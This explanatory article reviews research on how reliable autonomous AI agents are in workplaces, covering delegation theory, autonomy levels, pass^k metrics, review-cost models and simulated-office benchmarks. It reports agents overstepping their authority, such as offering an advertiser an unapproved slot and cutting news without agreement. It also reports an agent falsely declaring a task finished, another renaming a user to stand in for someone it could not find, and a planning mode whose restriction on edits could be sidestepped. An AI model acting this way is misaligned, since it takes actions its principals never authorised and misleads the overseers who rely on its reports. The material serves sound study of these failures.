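# Organisational context and the reliability of autonomous AI agents at work

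## Agents, organisations and reliability

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, files and databases. Companies use agents to answer customers, update records, draft documents and change software. In some firms, an agent takes requests from several colleagues at once through a team's chat channels. Such work requires more than general ability. An agent that writes a flawless contract can still promise a discount that only the sales director may grant, because it lacks information about the firm's rules, records and people. How much an agent should do on its own therefore depends on both the model and the organisation.

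The word "agent" has no standard meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them by the model's control over its own process and its use of tools. OpenAI's definition makes independence a requirement, which is awkward for anyone asking how independent an agent should be, so it is clearer to treat independence as a separate quantity.

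An agent's autonomy is how much it may decide and do before a person has to approve or correct it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. With the model and its tools held fixed, they describe five levels of increasing autonomy, each named after the user's role. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for pieces of it. A collaborator shares planning and execution with the agent. A consultant gives advice and direction while the agent leads, an approver signs off, and an observer only watches. A very capable model has little autonomy if it must ask before every step, while a weak one can run unattended on a narrow job. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act that an agent's tools give it. An agent that has only a calculator but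 works through figures all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. A firm can therefore limit which tools an agent has and, separately, what it may do without approval.

Organisational context means the facts, rules, history, roles and permissions of one organisation that bear on a task done there. Local competence is how reliably an agent does a kind of task in one organisation, as opposed to its general capability. The two can differ even in simulation. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) analysed runs of one model, Qwen-3.8-27b, on a benchmark (a standard test for scoring models) that imitates five businesses. The model's average success rate was 46% in consulting services and 64% in retail. Further training added 14.5 percentage points in banking support but only 3.9 in retail. Both the tasks and the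 rules differed between the businesses, so these differences can't be attributed to context alone. Still, a manager at the consulting firm who relied on the retail figure would have overestimated the agent's reliability there.

### Technical and organisational difficulty

Success on a test may not carry over to a workplace, partly because the two can be hard in different ways. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction from organisation theory between technical and organisational difficulty. Technical difficulty is how hard a task is once its goal, inputs and the authority to act are given. Organisational difficulty comes from the task's dependence on other people, their knowledge and their authority.

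Their main example is a human resources employee who, after a merger, has to set the service dates of a group of staff, the dates from which the firm counts their employment. The calculation may be trivial, but the right answer could depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some of these sources may contradict each other, some of the information may be confidential, and a deadline makes it matter whom the employee asks first. An agent given the correct start dates and the counting rule would finish in seconds, but one given only the request has to work out which document takes precedence, whom it may ask and who can settle a conflict.

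Barres and colleagues cross the two kinds of difficulty to get four types of task:

| | Low technical difficulty | High technical difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **High organisational difficulty** | Setting employees' service dates after a merger | Designing a clinical trial protocol for a new drug |
| **Low organisational difficulty** | Calculating current stock from the firm's planning system | Solving a complex engineering problem from a complete specification |

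The grid is conceptual, and nobody has measured where a given task falls on it. Some of the difficulty in the upper row is largely a matter of reasoning, since better models will be better at finding and reconciling documents. But better reasoning cannot supply a required approval or a fact that only a colleague knows. In another of the paper's examples, even a highly skilled nurse may not give a routine dose until a physician has ordered it and a pharmacist has checked it. The organisation can remove much of this difficulty without changing the model, by providing the information or granting the authority.

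Barres and colleagues call the matching skill "organizational navigation capability", by which they mean recognising how one's actions depend on other people's knowledge, authority and commitments, and adapting to that. They hold that it varies between settings and over time, so a single general score cannot establish an agent's competence in a particular setting. They also distinguish this capability from conduct. An agent may be able to find out who must approve a recommendation but still send it without approval, in which case the work has gone wrong even though the output is correct.

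### Six sources of organisational difficulty

The paper divides the organisational conditions around a task into six dimensions. The first is interdependence, or how far one activity relies on others. In the simplest case, people work separately towards a common total. In a harder case, one person's output is the next person's input. The reciprocal case is the hardest, because each side must keep adjusting to the other. For example, finance needs to know which posts a department plans to fill before it can set the salary budget, but the department needs to know the budget to decide on the posts.

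It matters who holds information, whether the sources agree, and whether anyone can write it down. A client's file may name one contact while the account manager knows that somebody else makes the decisions. Knowing how to persuade that person may be tacit knowledge, which its holders cannot readily put into words and others must infer from practice. An agent can search the file, but it can learn who makes the decisions only from the account manager, and it may be able to learn how to persuade that person only by watching the account manager work.

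Authority covers who may request, decide, approve or override. Formal authority comes with a position or a contract, whereas real authority is effective control, which often comes from knowing more. For example, a department head might sign every software purchase but always follow the IT administrator's advice. An agent that obtains the head's signature has followed the rule but may have failed to consult the administrator, whose objection would stop the purchase.

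Timing affects an agent's reliability because work can involve waiting, a required order of steps, and deadlines. If payroll closes at noon on Thursday, a correction that needs a manager's confirmation is useless at one o'clock, even if it is accurate.

People's interests may also differ, and rewards and penalties widen the difference. A salesperson whose bonus depends on signed orders wants to promise delivery in two weeks, while the warehouse manager, whose superiors count late shipments, wants four. An agent asked to "confirm the delivery date" becomes part of a negotiation between them.

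Finally, conditions can change while the work is under way. For example, an agent might book a room and lunch for a Tuesday meeting of twenty people, but before the caterer confirms, the organiser cuts the meeting to eight people and moves it to Friday.

In all six, the organisational difficulty comes from how people depend on each other, and the number of people involved is a poor guide to that. Two employees who need each other's answers can create more difficulty than forty who each fill in their own form.

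### How much of this existing tests cover

Barres and colleagues then counted how many published tests include any of the six dimensions. They gathered 522 prominent benchmarks from two industry indices, papers that major conferences had selected for talks or awards, and the published results of five large AI developers. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the paper or web page for each benchmark and had to support every positive label with a verbatim quotation. For 118 benchmarks (23%), the designers claimed to include at least one dimension. About half of those 118 had only one.

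Coverage was also narrow, with information appearing in 66 of the 522 benchmarks, authority in 27 and interdependence in 19. All 27 used formal authority, most often a written policy for the agent to follow, and only two benchmarks included tacit knowledge. GDPval, a well-known test built from real professional assignments, has none of the six dimensions by this count, because the agent works alone and is given all the materials. Only 81 benchmarks reported a separate result for any dimension, so even when a test includes an approval step, the score seldom shows whether the agent failed at the approval or at the task. The share is rising, from 1 of 49 benchmarks published before 2023 to 42 of 129 in 2026, though part of the rise reflects a new preference for agent tests in the indices.

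The count relies on what designers wrote about their tests, so it misses any condition that a task contains but its paper omits. When the researchers repeated the labelling for 40 benchmarks, the two passes agreed on 94% of the claims, which is evidence that the method is repeatable but not that it is accurate. The count also does not rule out the existence of suitable tests, since 402 of a second sample of 523 conference benchmarks about organisations or games had at least one dimension. However, most of those 402 are not tests the field uses to judge its models.

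Two of the four researchers, Victor Barres and Aden Barton, work at Mercor, a company that sells evaluations of AI models. *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor*, a press summary, describes the company's business as expert-made tests for measuring and improving language models. Weinberg and Hornstein reported in *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that about 91% of Mercor's revenue in one half-year came from makers of foundation models, the large general models that other products run on. A gap in the established tests is a convenient finding for such a firm, but the paper prints its definitions and prompts in full, so a rival could redo the count.

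### Measuring reliability

A single run of any test is weak evidence of whether an agent is dependable, because the same agent can succeed at a task once and fail it the next time. This is partly because language models choose words with some randomness. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turned this randomness off wherever the provider allowed it and ran every task five times. Outcomes still varied, for reasons that can include hardware rounding and server load.

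Researchers therefore repeat each task and report three figures. The average success rate on a single run is pass@1. The share of tasks solved in at least one of k runs is pass@k. The share solved in all k runs is pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced for a test of customer service agents. If an agent has a chance p of solving a particular task, and the runs are independent, then for that task

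pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k,

and the benchmark's figure is the average of these values over all its tasks.

The order of those steps matters. In an invented example, an office agent has two tasks. It files expense claims correctly every time, and it reschedules supplier meetings correctly 40% of the time.

| | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expense claims | 100% | 100% | 100% |
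| Supplier meetings | 40% | 78% | 6% |
| Average | 70% | 89% | 53% |

The expected share of tasks solved in all three runs is 53%. Cubing the 70% average gives 34%, which is correct only if the agent has a 70% chance of solving each task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the same calculation to turn a 75% success rate into about 42% over three trials, which is right for a single task but not for a set of tasks that vary in difficulty. In the original experiments of Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single run and about 25% in all eight runs. Raising 61% to the eighth power gives only 2%, which is far too low because the model's failures were concentrated in some tasks and rare in others.

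This clustering is why consistency matters as well as the average success rate. Over a hundred jobs, half of each type, an agent with a 70% chance of success on both tasks would fail about thirty times, as would the office agent. But a manager can leave expense claims to the office agent and check every rescheduled meeting, while the other agent might fail on any job, so neither task can be left to it. The office agent's higher pass^3 (53% against 34%) reflects that difference, and the task-by-task results show which task it fails on.

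Small samples can make reliability hard to measure. Suppose an agent reschedules ten meetings and gets four right. Cubing the observed 40% success rate puts the chance of three successes in three runs at 6.4%. Milletarì and Kundu explain that this method gives too high an estimate on average, because chance variation in the observed rate raises its cube more than it lowers it. The unbiased method calculates the share of all possible groups of three runs in which every run succeeded. Only four of the 120 groups meet that condition, so the estimate is 3.3%. Repeating the same tasks is also no substitute for testing a wider variety of them. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu put the standard error of the average at 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have reduced it to 2.5 points and made the estimate of the agent's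 general performance look far more certain than it was.

Which figure to use depends on what happens after a failure. A programmer with good automatic checks can let an agent try five times and keep the version that works, so pass@5 is a good measure there. When an agent writes to customers, no such check comes first, so its first email reaches the customer and a better second attempt can't undo it. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for this second kind of work, where the agent must handle the same request consistently for thousands of people.

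Agents still solve far more tasks at least once than they solve every time. In *CoworkerBench*, a simulated workplace, Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) found that the best agent solved 84.0% of tasks at least once in three runs (pass@3) and 50.0% in all three (pass^3). For coding agents, *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports a two- to threefold drop from pass@3 to pass^3. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that overall reliability had improved only a little, while accuracy had risen much faster.

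An agent with a high pass^k may still need supervision. The choice of k is a convention, and an agent with less than a perfect success rate on a task will eventually fail it if k is large enough. The measure also gives a misspelt name the same weight as a deleted database. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat consistency as one part of reliability, alongside robustness (whether the agent copes when a request is rephrased), predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how bad its failures are). They add that the standard should rise with autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work before it goes out. If nobody checks, about a tenth of the work goes out wrong. Whether that is tolerable depends on the harm a mistake would do and the cost of paying someone to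 check, which theories of delegation weigh against each other.

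## Theory of when an agent should decide alone

Economists and organisation theorists studied delegation long before AI agents existed. Much of their work concerns cases where the person with the right to decide lacks the relevant facts and someone else has them. An AI agent with great general skill but little local knowledge may lack both the facts and the right to decide.

### Local and tacit knowledge

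The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, distinguished scientific knowledge, which a well-chosen body of experts might hold, from "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of half-empty steamers he can fill or an estate agent's knowledge of temporary opportunities. Hayek was arguing against central planning of a whole economy. Planners work from statistics, which combine items that differ in location or quality and so lose details that a decision may depend on. They must therefore leave such decisions to the "man on the spot". That person still needs some outside information, which prices supply in a market. A manufacturer who uses tin, for example, needs to know that tin has become more expensive, but not why.

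A general-purpose model resembles Hayek's body of experts. It can apply accounting and contract law well, but it lacks the fact that a certain customer always pays a month late and in full. On Hayek's reasoning, the firm should either let the clerk who knows this set the customer's credit limit or get the clerk's knowledge to the agent. Getting the knowledge to an agent is easier than getting it to a planning board, because an agent can read thousands of original messages instead of depending on statistics. But someone must have written the fact down, and few signals inside a firm summarise local knowledge as compactly as a price does.

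Some knowledge cannot be written down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". In an article in *Reviews of Modern Physics*, he explained that people grasp a whole by relying on details they are not directly attending to, and so cannot list those details. An account manager may sense from an email that a client is about to leave, but be unable to point to the words that suggested it. If that manager writes a handbook, it will omit those signs, and an agent that follows it perfectly will miss them.

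Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, argue that AI can still acquire tacit knowledge because it learns from examples and needs no explicit rules. The argument is convincing where a firm has plenty of examples, such as ten years of client emails and a record of which clients left. It is weaker for judgements that the firm makes only twice a year or settles in conversation. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations*, report that formal documents rarely capture informal rules and the handling of exceptions, though they base this on experience from their own projects rather than on measurement. A new employee picks up such things by working there, but a model learns from last month's work only if someone arranges for it to receive the results.

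### The right to decide

Knowing the facts does not entitle anyone to act on them. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled the difference between formal authority (the right to decide) and real authority (effective control). A superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worthwhile. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. The superior's favourite project is worth B to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α measures how far their interests agree. If she keeps the right to decide, her expected gain, before the cost of her own investigation, is

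EB + (1 − E)eαB.

When she knows the facts, she picks her favourite. When she doesn't, she rubber-stamps the subordinate's proposal, because a blind choice of her own could be worse. If she gives the right away, her expected gain is

eαB + (1 − e)EB.

With E and e fixed, keeping the right to decide is better by Ee(1 − α)B. Formal authority therefore matters only when both parties know the facts and want different things.

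Delegation can benefit the superior because a subordinate whom nobody can overrule has more reason to investigate, which raises e. Suppose that B = 100, α = 0.8, and e and E are both 0.5. The superior expects 70 if she keeps the right to decide and 65 if she delegates it. But if delegation raises e to 0.9 and E stays at 0.5, she expects 77 from delegating.

This benefit largely disappears for an AI agent. The employee in the model works harder because a favourite project brings a private benefit, whereas an agent's effort depends on its training, its instructions and the computing time its user pays for. Removing the approval step saves the manager's time but gives the agent no new motive to learn about the firm.

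An agent also differs from an employee in what it does when it doesn't know the answer. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who has learned nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing, because at least one of the possible projects is bad enough to make guessing too risky. Language models often guess. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, warn that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, add that people without expertise in the subject cannot tell a model's errors from its correct output. Rubber-stamping therefore makes sense with a subordinate who speaks up only when informed, but with an agent that always has a proposal, it means approving guesses too.

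Aghion and Tirole argue that superiors with many subordinates or little time are more likely to rubber-stamp decisions because they learn less about each one. Real authority then passes to the subordinate, though nobody granted it. A manager who receives two hundred approval requests a day from an agent is in the same position. Software settings can also mislead people about what an agent can do alone. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) found that one coding agent's planning mode blocked its ordinary editing tool but left other ways to make the same edits, so the agent could do as much alone as before.

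Aghion and Tirole describe a middle course, which they call contingent delegation. The subordinate acts without prior approval, and the superior evaluates the result and can stop the project at some loss. She will stop it only if letting it continue would cause a greater loss than reversing it. This suits an agent that drafts replies or flags database entries, but not one that sends the replies, because a sent reply may be impossible to reverse.

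### Passing problems upward

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, explained why firms have layers. Because it is hard to find out in advance who can solve which problem, production workers learn to handle the common problems and pass the rest to specialists, who work only on the exceptions. The obvious application is to let an agent handle routine requests and escalate the unusual ones.

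That arrangement works only if the agent can tell which requests are unusual. A refund request may look ordinary but come from a customer who is suing the firm. An agent that doesn't know about the lawsuit will treat the request as routine and won't pass it on, however well it reasons. A manager can also be the wrong person to ask. In Ide and Talamàs's version of the model, each problem has a single level of difficulty, and anyone whose knowledge exceeds that level can solve it. But an agent may know more law than the firm's managers and less about a client than the newest assistant, in which case it should ask the assistant.

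Economists have since added AI to Garicano's model. Ide and Talamàs find that total output is higher when AI agents may work on their own than when they may only advise, although the least knowledgeable people benefit more from AI that only advises. Their agents either solve a problem or fail to. Xu and colleagues also allow for confident wrong answers, which someone must spend time checking, and assume that workers can check output only within their own expertise. In their model, a firm that gives junior work to AI hires fewer but more knowledgeable juniors. As the AI improves, the number of workers per expert first falls and then rises. A firm that hands work to an agent may therefore still need people who know that work as much as it did before.

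### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have for decades graded the many possible arrangements between an agent that always asks and one that never does. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. Feng and colleagues describe five levels, each named for the user's role, over which the user's means of control shrink. Their example is a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator has full control of the research. A collaborator might leave the reading to the agent but can take over the agent's part at any time. A consultant comments on the plan and answers questions about which literature to pursue, but cannot take over directly. An approver supplies a missing password, or accepts or rejects a format the agent has already chosen. An observer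 can only read the activity log and press an emergency stop.

For an agent that lacks local knowledge, moving the user from consultant to approver is the risky step. A consultant gets open questions, such as who will read the report, and can answer with facts the agent did not know it needed, whereas an approver gets a finished proposal and has to notice what is missing. Feng and colleagues list three unsolved problems at the approver level. Users may approve without thinking, an agent whose objective conflicts with theirs could exploit that to gain more autonomy, and agents cannot reliably tell which actions matter enough to need approval.

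Feng and colleagues also propose assisted evaluation as a way to find the right level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate falls below a chosen threshold, a user approves or rejects its actions, then advises it, then shares the work, until the agent reaches the threshold. The least help it needs to get there determines its level. They propose that an outside body certify the result, and that the certificate be renewed whenever the agent's tools or environment change. By the same logic, a result from one firm does not transfer to another. A single level does not fit a whole job either, since an agent may need no help with expense claims but need a user's advice on supplier meetings.

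Tomašev and colleagues would instead adjust oversight to the task, based on how serious a failure would be, how easily someone can verify the result, whether anyone can undo it, how much background the task requires and how subjective success is. They think fixed checkpoints may be enough in stable conditions, but in uncertain ones they would rather have the agent raise a question when it meets something odd. To do that, the agent must again notice when a permitted request makes no sense in its setting.

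### When review pays

A simple calculation combines several of these considerations. Suppose that an agent does a task correctly with probability p and that an error costs L. Without review, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. A review costs c and catches a share d of the errors, and the reviewer puts right whatever the review catches. The expected cost with review is then

c + (1 − p)(1 − d)L.

Subtracting this from the loss without review shows that review pays when

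(1 − p)dL > c.

The left side is the loss that review prevents. With d = 0.6 and c = 20, the results are as follows:

| p | L | Loss prevented by review | Total expected cost without review | Total expected cost with review | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1,000 | 30 | 50 | 40 | Yes |
| 0.98 | 1,000 | 12 | 20 | 28 | No |
| 0.98 | 50,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 420 | Yes |

The break-even success rate, 1 − c/(dL), is about 96.7% when an error costs 1,000 and above 99.9% when an error costs 50,000. A single threshold for the whole firm is therefore a mistake, even for the same agent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about fields in financial documents, using an equivalent rule stated in terms of the errors that remain after review.

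The p in the rule is local competence, the agent's success rate in the firm that uses it. Suppose an agent succeeds 98% of the time on a vendor's test but 95% of the time in the firm that buys it. A manager who uses the vendor's figure will drop a review that would have saved more than it cost.

The other terms are just as easy to get wrong. Participants in the user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) missed small but important errors, and *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that review gets worse when approval requests are too frequent. If d drops from 0.6 to 0.3, the loss prevented in the first row falls from 30 to 15, which is less than the review costs, even though the agent has not improved. Reviewers can also spoil correct work. If they spoil 2% of it, at the same cost per error, the loss prevented in the first row falls from 30 to 11, again less than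 the review costs. In *READY or Not* (2026), which tests whether agents qualify for use in firms, how much of the reliability range was reachable depended more on the assumed quality of human review than on the agents' capability.

The rule also does not determine whether the firm should use the agent at all. In the last row of the table, review is well worth its price, but each task still has an expected cost of 420. If the work is worth 300 to the firm and nobody can improve the review, a person should do the work instead.

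*Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer. The researchers told the model that looking up a line would take 3 minutes and that missing an error would waste 10 hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it was worth doing once the error rate exceeded 4.5%. In 540 sessions, almost every review checked either everything or nothing, and the model switched from one to the other near that rate. At an error rate of 5%, 54% of the reviews covered every line. Partial checks also had some value in this test, so all-or-nothing checking was not the best policy. The result concerns one model that was given these times in its instructions, and a manager seldom knows how large the loss from a missed error would be.

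### Errors over many steps

Most work that a firm would hand to an agent takes many steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability s, and any failure spoils the task, then the chance of completing n steps is s^n. With s = 0.95 and n = 20,

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36.

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would correctly finish only about a third of tasks with roughly 20 steps. To finish 90% of them, it would have to get about 99.5% of steps right.

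If the agent notices and repairs 80% of its errors before they do harm, its effective success rate per step rises from 95% to 99%, and its chance of completing all twenty steps rises to 82%. Recovery depends on some sign that a step has failed. A coding agent gets one when a program crashes, but an office agent that applies last year's discount gets no error message. A lack of local knowledge can therefore both cause an error and prevent the agent from recovering.

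As with repeated runs, the formula underestimates how many tasks an agent completes when errors cluster. If an agent gets every step right in half of its tasks and 90% of steps right in the other half, its average is still 95%, but it completes about 56% of tasks.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the repeated risk in the formula from other ways errors develop, such as contamination, where the agent stores a wrong fact and reuses it, and cascades, where one error affects several later steps. If an agent records the wrong approver at step 3, the next seventeen steps may be consistent with one another and all wrong. The run had already failed at step 3, so contamination does not lower the 36% figure, but it makes the failure more damaging and harder to repair. Some damage remains even after repair, since restoring a database does not recall emails the agent sent using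 its data.

The timing of a review therefore matters. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) treats this as choosing a few stages at which a person inspects the work so far, with a cost for each inspection. In the twenty-step example, one perfect check after step 10 would raise the chance of success from 36% to about 60%, but only if the agent had done nothing irreversible by then. A check just before the first email to a customer may therefore be more useful than one at the midpoint.

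Compounding also gives a reason to review some actions and leave others alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models the expected cost per action as

c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa),

where a is the share of actions without review, h is the basic harm from an unreviewed action, and β measures how far errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If errors do not spread (β = 0), the cheapest policy is to review everything or nothing. If c = 20, h = 10 and β = 1, both extremes cost 20 per action, while reviewing half costs 17.5. The model assumes that review catches every error, so it flatters review, but the reason for a mixed policy remains when review is imperfect.

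### Three explanations of workplace failure

AI has so far had smaller economic effects than the progress of the models would suggest. Barres and colleagues propose that organisational difficulty may be one of several reasons. A capable agent's failure in a workplace has three rival explanations, each calling for a different remedy.

One explanation for an agent's failures is missing information. Reasoning cannot recover a fact that is absent from everything the agent can read, and Hayek and Polanyi both give reasons to expect many such facts. A brilliant consultant with the same files would make the same mistakes on their first day in the office. If this explanation is right, failures should concentrate in tasks that depend on unwritten facts, and an average employee with years in the firm should outperform both the agent and the consultant.

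Another explanation is poor judgement about authority. An agent with every relevant fact may still act without approval or disclose its work to the wrong person. Its tools often permit more than its role does, as when a payment system accepts a refund of any size from an agent whose limit is 100. Tomašev and colleagues add that a tendency to please and follow instructions may make an agent reluctant to challenge a request. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) examines whether agents use their authority as users expect, whereas earlier research examined how much authority users hand over. If this explanation is right, we would expect much of the failed work to be correct in content but done without approval or disclosed to the wrong person, even when the agent could see the approval rules.

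The remaining explanation is insufficient general capability. Much of what looks like missing context may be a failure to search for a document, to notice that two documents conflict, or to apply a rule at step 18 that the agent read at step 2. These are general skills, and long tasks magnify small differences in them. Raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% raises the success rate on a twenty-step task from 36% to 82%, which could look as if the agent had suddenly learned how the firm works. A stronger model might also infer that a large payment probably needs a signature, and ask. If this explanation is right, agents should fail about as often on tasks of the same length that come with full information and authority.

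The explanations also differ in what should happen when a firm changes one thing and holds the rest constant:

| Change | If information is missing | If judgement about authority is poor | If general capability is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply every relevant fact, including the approval rules | Most failures disappear | The agent still oversteps, or asks needlessly | Failures persist in long or intricate tasks |
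| Block actions beyond the agent's authority | Wrong answers continue | Overstepping stops and the work is otherwise sound | Wrong answers continue |
| Use a stronger model with the same records and permissions | Little improvement | Little improvement, unless its training covered such judgement | Large improvement |

All three causes can operate in one firm, and a single incident rarely shows which one was responsible. If an agent pays an invoice without the finance director's approval, it may never have been given the approval policy, have had the policy and paid anyway, or have lost track of the policy partway through the task. The payment looks the same in each case, so telling the causes apart requires tests that control what information the agent has and what it is allowed to do.

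## Simulated workplaces

In a simulated workplace, an agent does a job using working copies of office software that hold a fictional company's messages and files. In many of these tests, other language models play its colleagues. Because the researchers invented the company, they know what the agent could have found out and what it was authorised to do, which is often unclear after an incident in a real firm. They can also repeat the same simulated day several times.

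### An early simulated company

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024) simulates a small software start-up with a code repository, shared documents, a project tracker and a chat system. An agent receives one of 175 tasks and can message colleagues played by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each with a role and responsibilities. Programs do most of the grading by checking milestones, such as whether the agent has started a server. In a later revision of the paper, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks.

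The models did better at software engineering than at administration and finance, which most people would find easier. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because code is plentiful in public training data, while administrative records stay inside companies. Tasks that needed the chat system were also hard. In one, the agent asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next, was told Chen Xinyi, and then declared the task finished without contacting her. In another, the agent couldn't find the person it had to question, so it renamed another user to match that person's name.

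Models have improved so much since then that these scores are mainly of historical interest. The tasks were fairly straightforward, and nobody measured how well people would do on them. Colleagues mostly supplied information and seldom wanted anything that conflicted with the agent's work. *WorkWorlds* (2026) points out that each task creates or resets its own environment, so the company had no continuing history.

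### A workday in CoworkerBench

*CoworkerBench* (Barres et al., November 2026) makes colleagues the source of difficulty. The agent takes over a job for one working day. The benchmark has 100 of these workdays across 60 occupations, and a language model plays 482 colleagues with their own goals and authority. The agent starts with a job title, a name and a folder that holds the firm's handbook and notes on current work. It is not given a task and has to find out the rest from its inbox and from whoever contacts it.

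The simulated colleagues must be able to pressure the agent or refuse its requests, but their behaviour must be controlled enough that every run poses the same problem. A colleague therefore acts only when it receives something the agent has sent or changed, or when a script prompts it. The model playing the colleague writes most of the wording, while ordinary software controls when the colleague acts and delivers its messages. The researchers discard any run in which a scripted event does not happen as written.

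The clock moves only when the agent acts. Each turn takes 30 simulated seconds, whichever model is used, and the agent can also choose to wait. Server speed therefore has no effect on whether an agent meets a deadline, and an agent that misses one has done things in the wrong order or waited too long.

One simulated workday shows how easy work becomes difficult. The agent is a financial analyst who has to finish a board presentation for the finance chief by 16:00. A dashboard lists the customer acquisition cost as $1,840, and the marketing chief wants the agent to say this is wrong before she writes to the chief executive at 10:00. She outranks the agent but has no authority to assign it work. The colleague who knows how the dashboard calculates the figure is in a meeting until 11:00, when he explains that it is correct and just includes more kinds of cost. The agent fails the workday if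 it gives in at 09:45 and answers "Most likely yes".

The 100 days have 566 checks, of which 404 require an action and 162 forbid one. For each check, the designers had to identify where in the simulated company the agent could learn what was expected. They also replayed a correct version of every day, which had to pass all its checks, and about seven deliberately wrong versions, which had to fail the relevant ones. After a real run, the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reads the messages and files that remain and grades each check. The agent passes the day only if it passes every check.

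### The advertiser's replacement slot

On another workday, the agent is the programming director of a television station. A network broadcast is about to displace a local programme, *Football Weekly*. The agent has to update the listings, send out a revised schedule and keep the control room and newsroom informed. At 16:05 an advertiser emails to ask whether the programme is still on at 9:00 that night, because a booster club is gathering at 8:45 to watch it.

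The agent's files include the advertiser's contract, which requires the station's general sales manager to approve any replacement airing. The agent may therefore reply that the programme is off and that the sales manager will be in touch. It may not suggest a particular slot, even subject to confirmation, until the sales manager has approved that slot in writing.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best agent in the study, worked through this day three times:

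1. On the first run it revised the schedule and informed its colleagues, but it also offered the advertiser a slot before the sales manager had agreed. The advertiser replied as if the slot was available. The agent later wrote that there was no confirmed date, but the advertiser had already acted on the offer in her reply. The agent also left out a required update to her and sent a plan that shortened or dropped the news without the news director's agreement. It passed 9 of the 12 checks.
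2. On the second run it passed all 12.
3. On the third run it passed 11, and its only failure was another unapproved offer.

Barres and colleagues chose this example after reading the results, so it illustrates a failure without showing how common it is. It does help to choose between the three explanations of workplace failure: missing information, poor judgement about authority and insufficient general capability. The contract was in the files on all three runs, so missing information cannot be the cause. The agent did the whole job on one run, so it was capable of doing it. The failed check can't distinguish a careless search from poor judgement about authority, because an agent that never opened the contract would fail in the same way as one that read it and made the offer anyway.

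### Passing once and passing every time

Barres and colleagues tested eleven models, nine of them at two levels of reasoning effort (how much a model works through a problem before it acts). Each of the resulting 20 configurations attempted every workday three times. GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort passed 68.2% of the days on a single run. On the 94 days with grades for all three of its runs, it passed 84.0% at least once and 50.0% every time.

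These figures are closer together than independent failures at a uniform rate would make them. If the agent had the same 68.2% chance on every day, it would pass about 97% of days at least once (1 − 0.318³) and about 32% every time (0.682³). In fact its results were concentrated in particular days:

| Result over three runs | Days observed | Days expected with the same chance on every day |
|---|---|---|
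| Passed every time | 47 | 30 |
| Passed once or twice | 32 | 61 |
| Never passed | 15 | 3 |

The agent could do some of the jobs reliably and others not at all, but three runs are too few for a manager to be sure which. An agent with an 80% chance of passing a given day would pass it three times in a row about half the time, so the agent would probably fail some of the 47 days if they were run more times. On 16 of the 32 days with mixed results, the agent did something it was forbidden to do during a failing run, and a later success would not have repaired the damage.

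The choice of measure also changes how the models compare:

| Model at its highest tested effort | One run | At least once in three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 68.2% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.3% | 81.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.3% | 69.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.0% | 61.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 71.0% | 24.0% |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have similar results on a single run, but Opus 5.5 has more days that it passes at least once, and GPT-6 Astra has more that it passes every time. With only 100 days, many of the gaps between models could be due to chance, and seven configurations are statistically tied for first in the last column.

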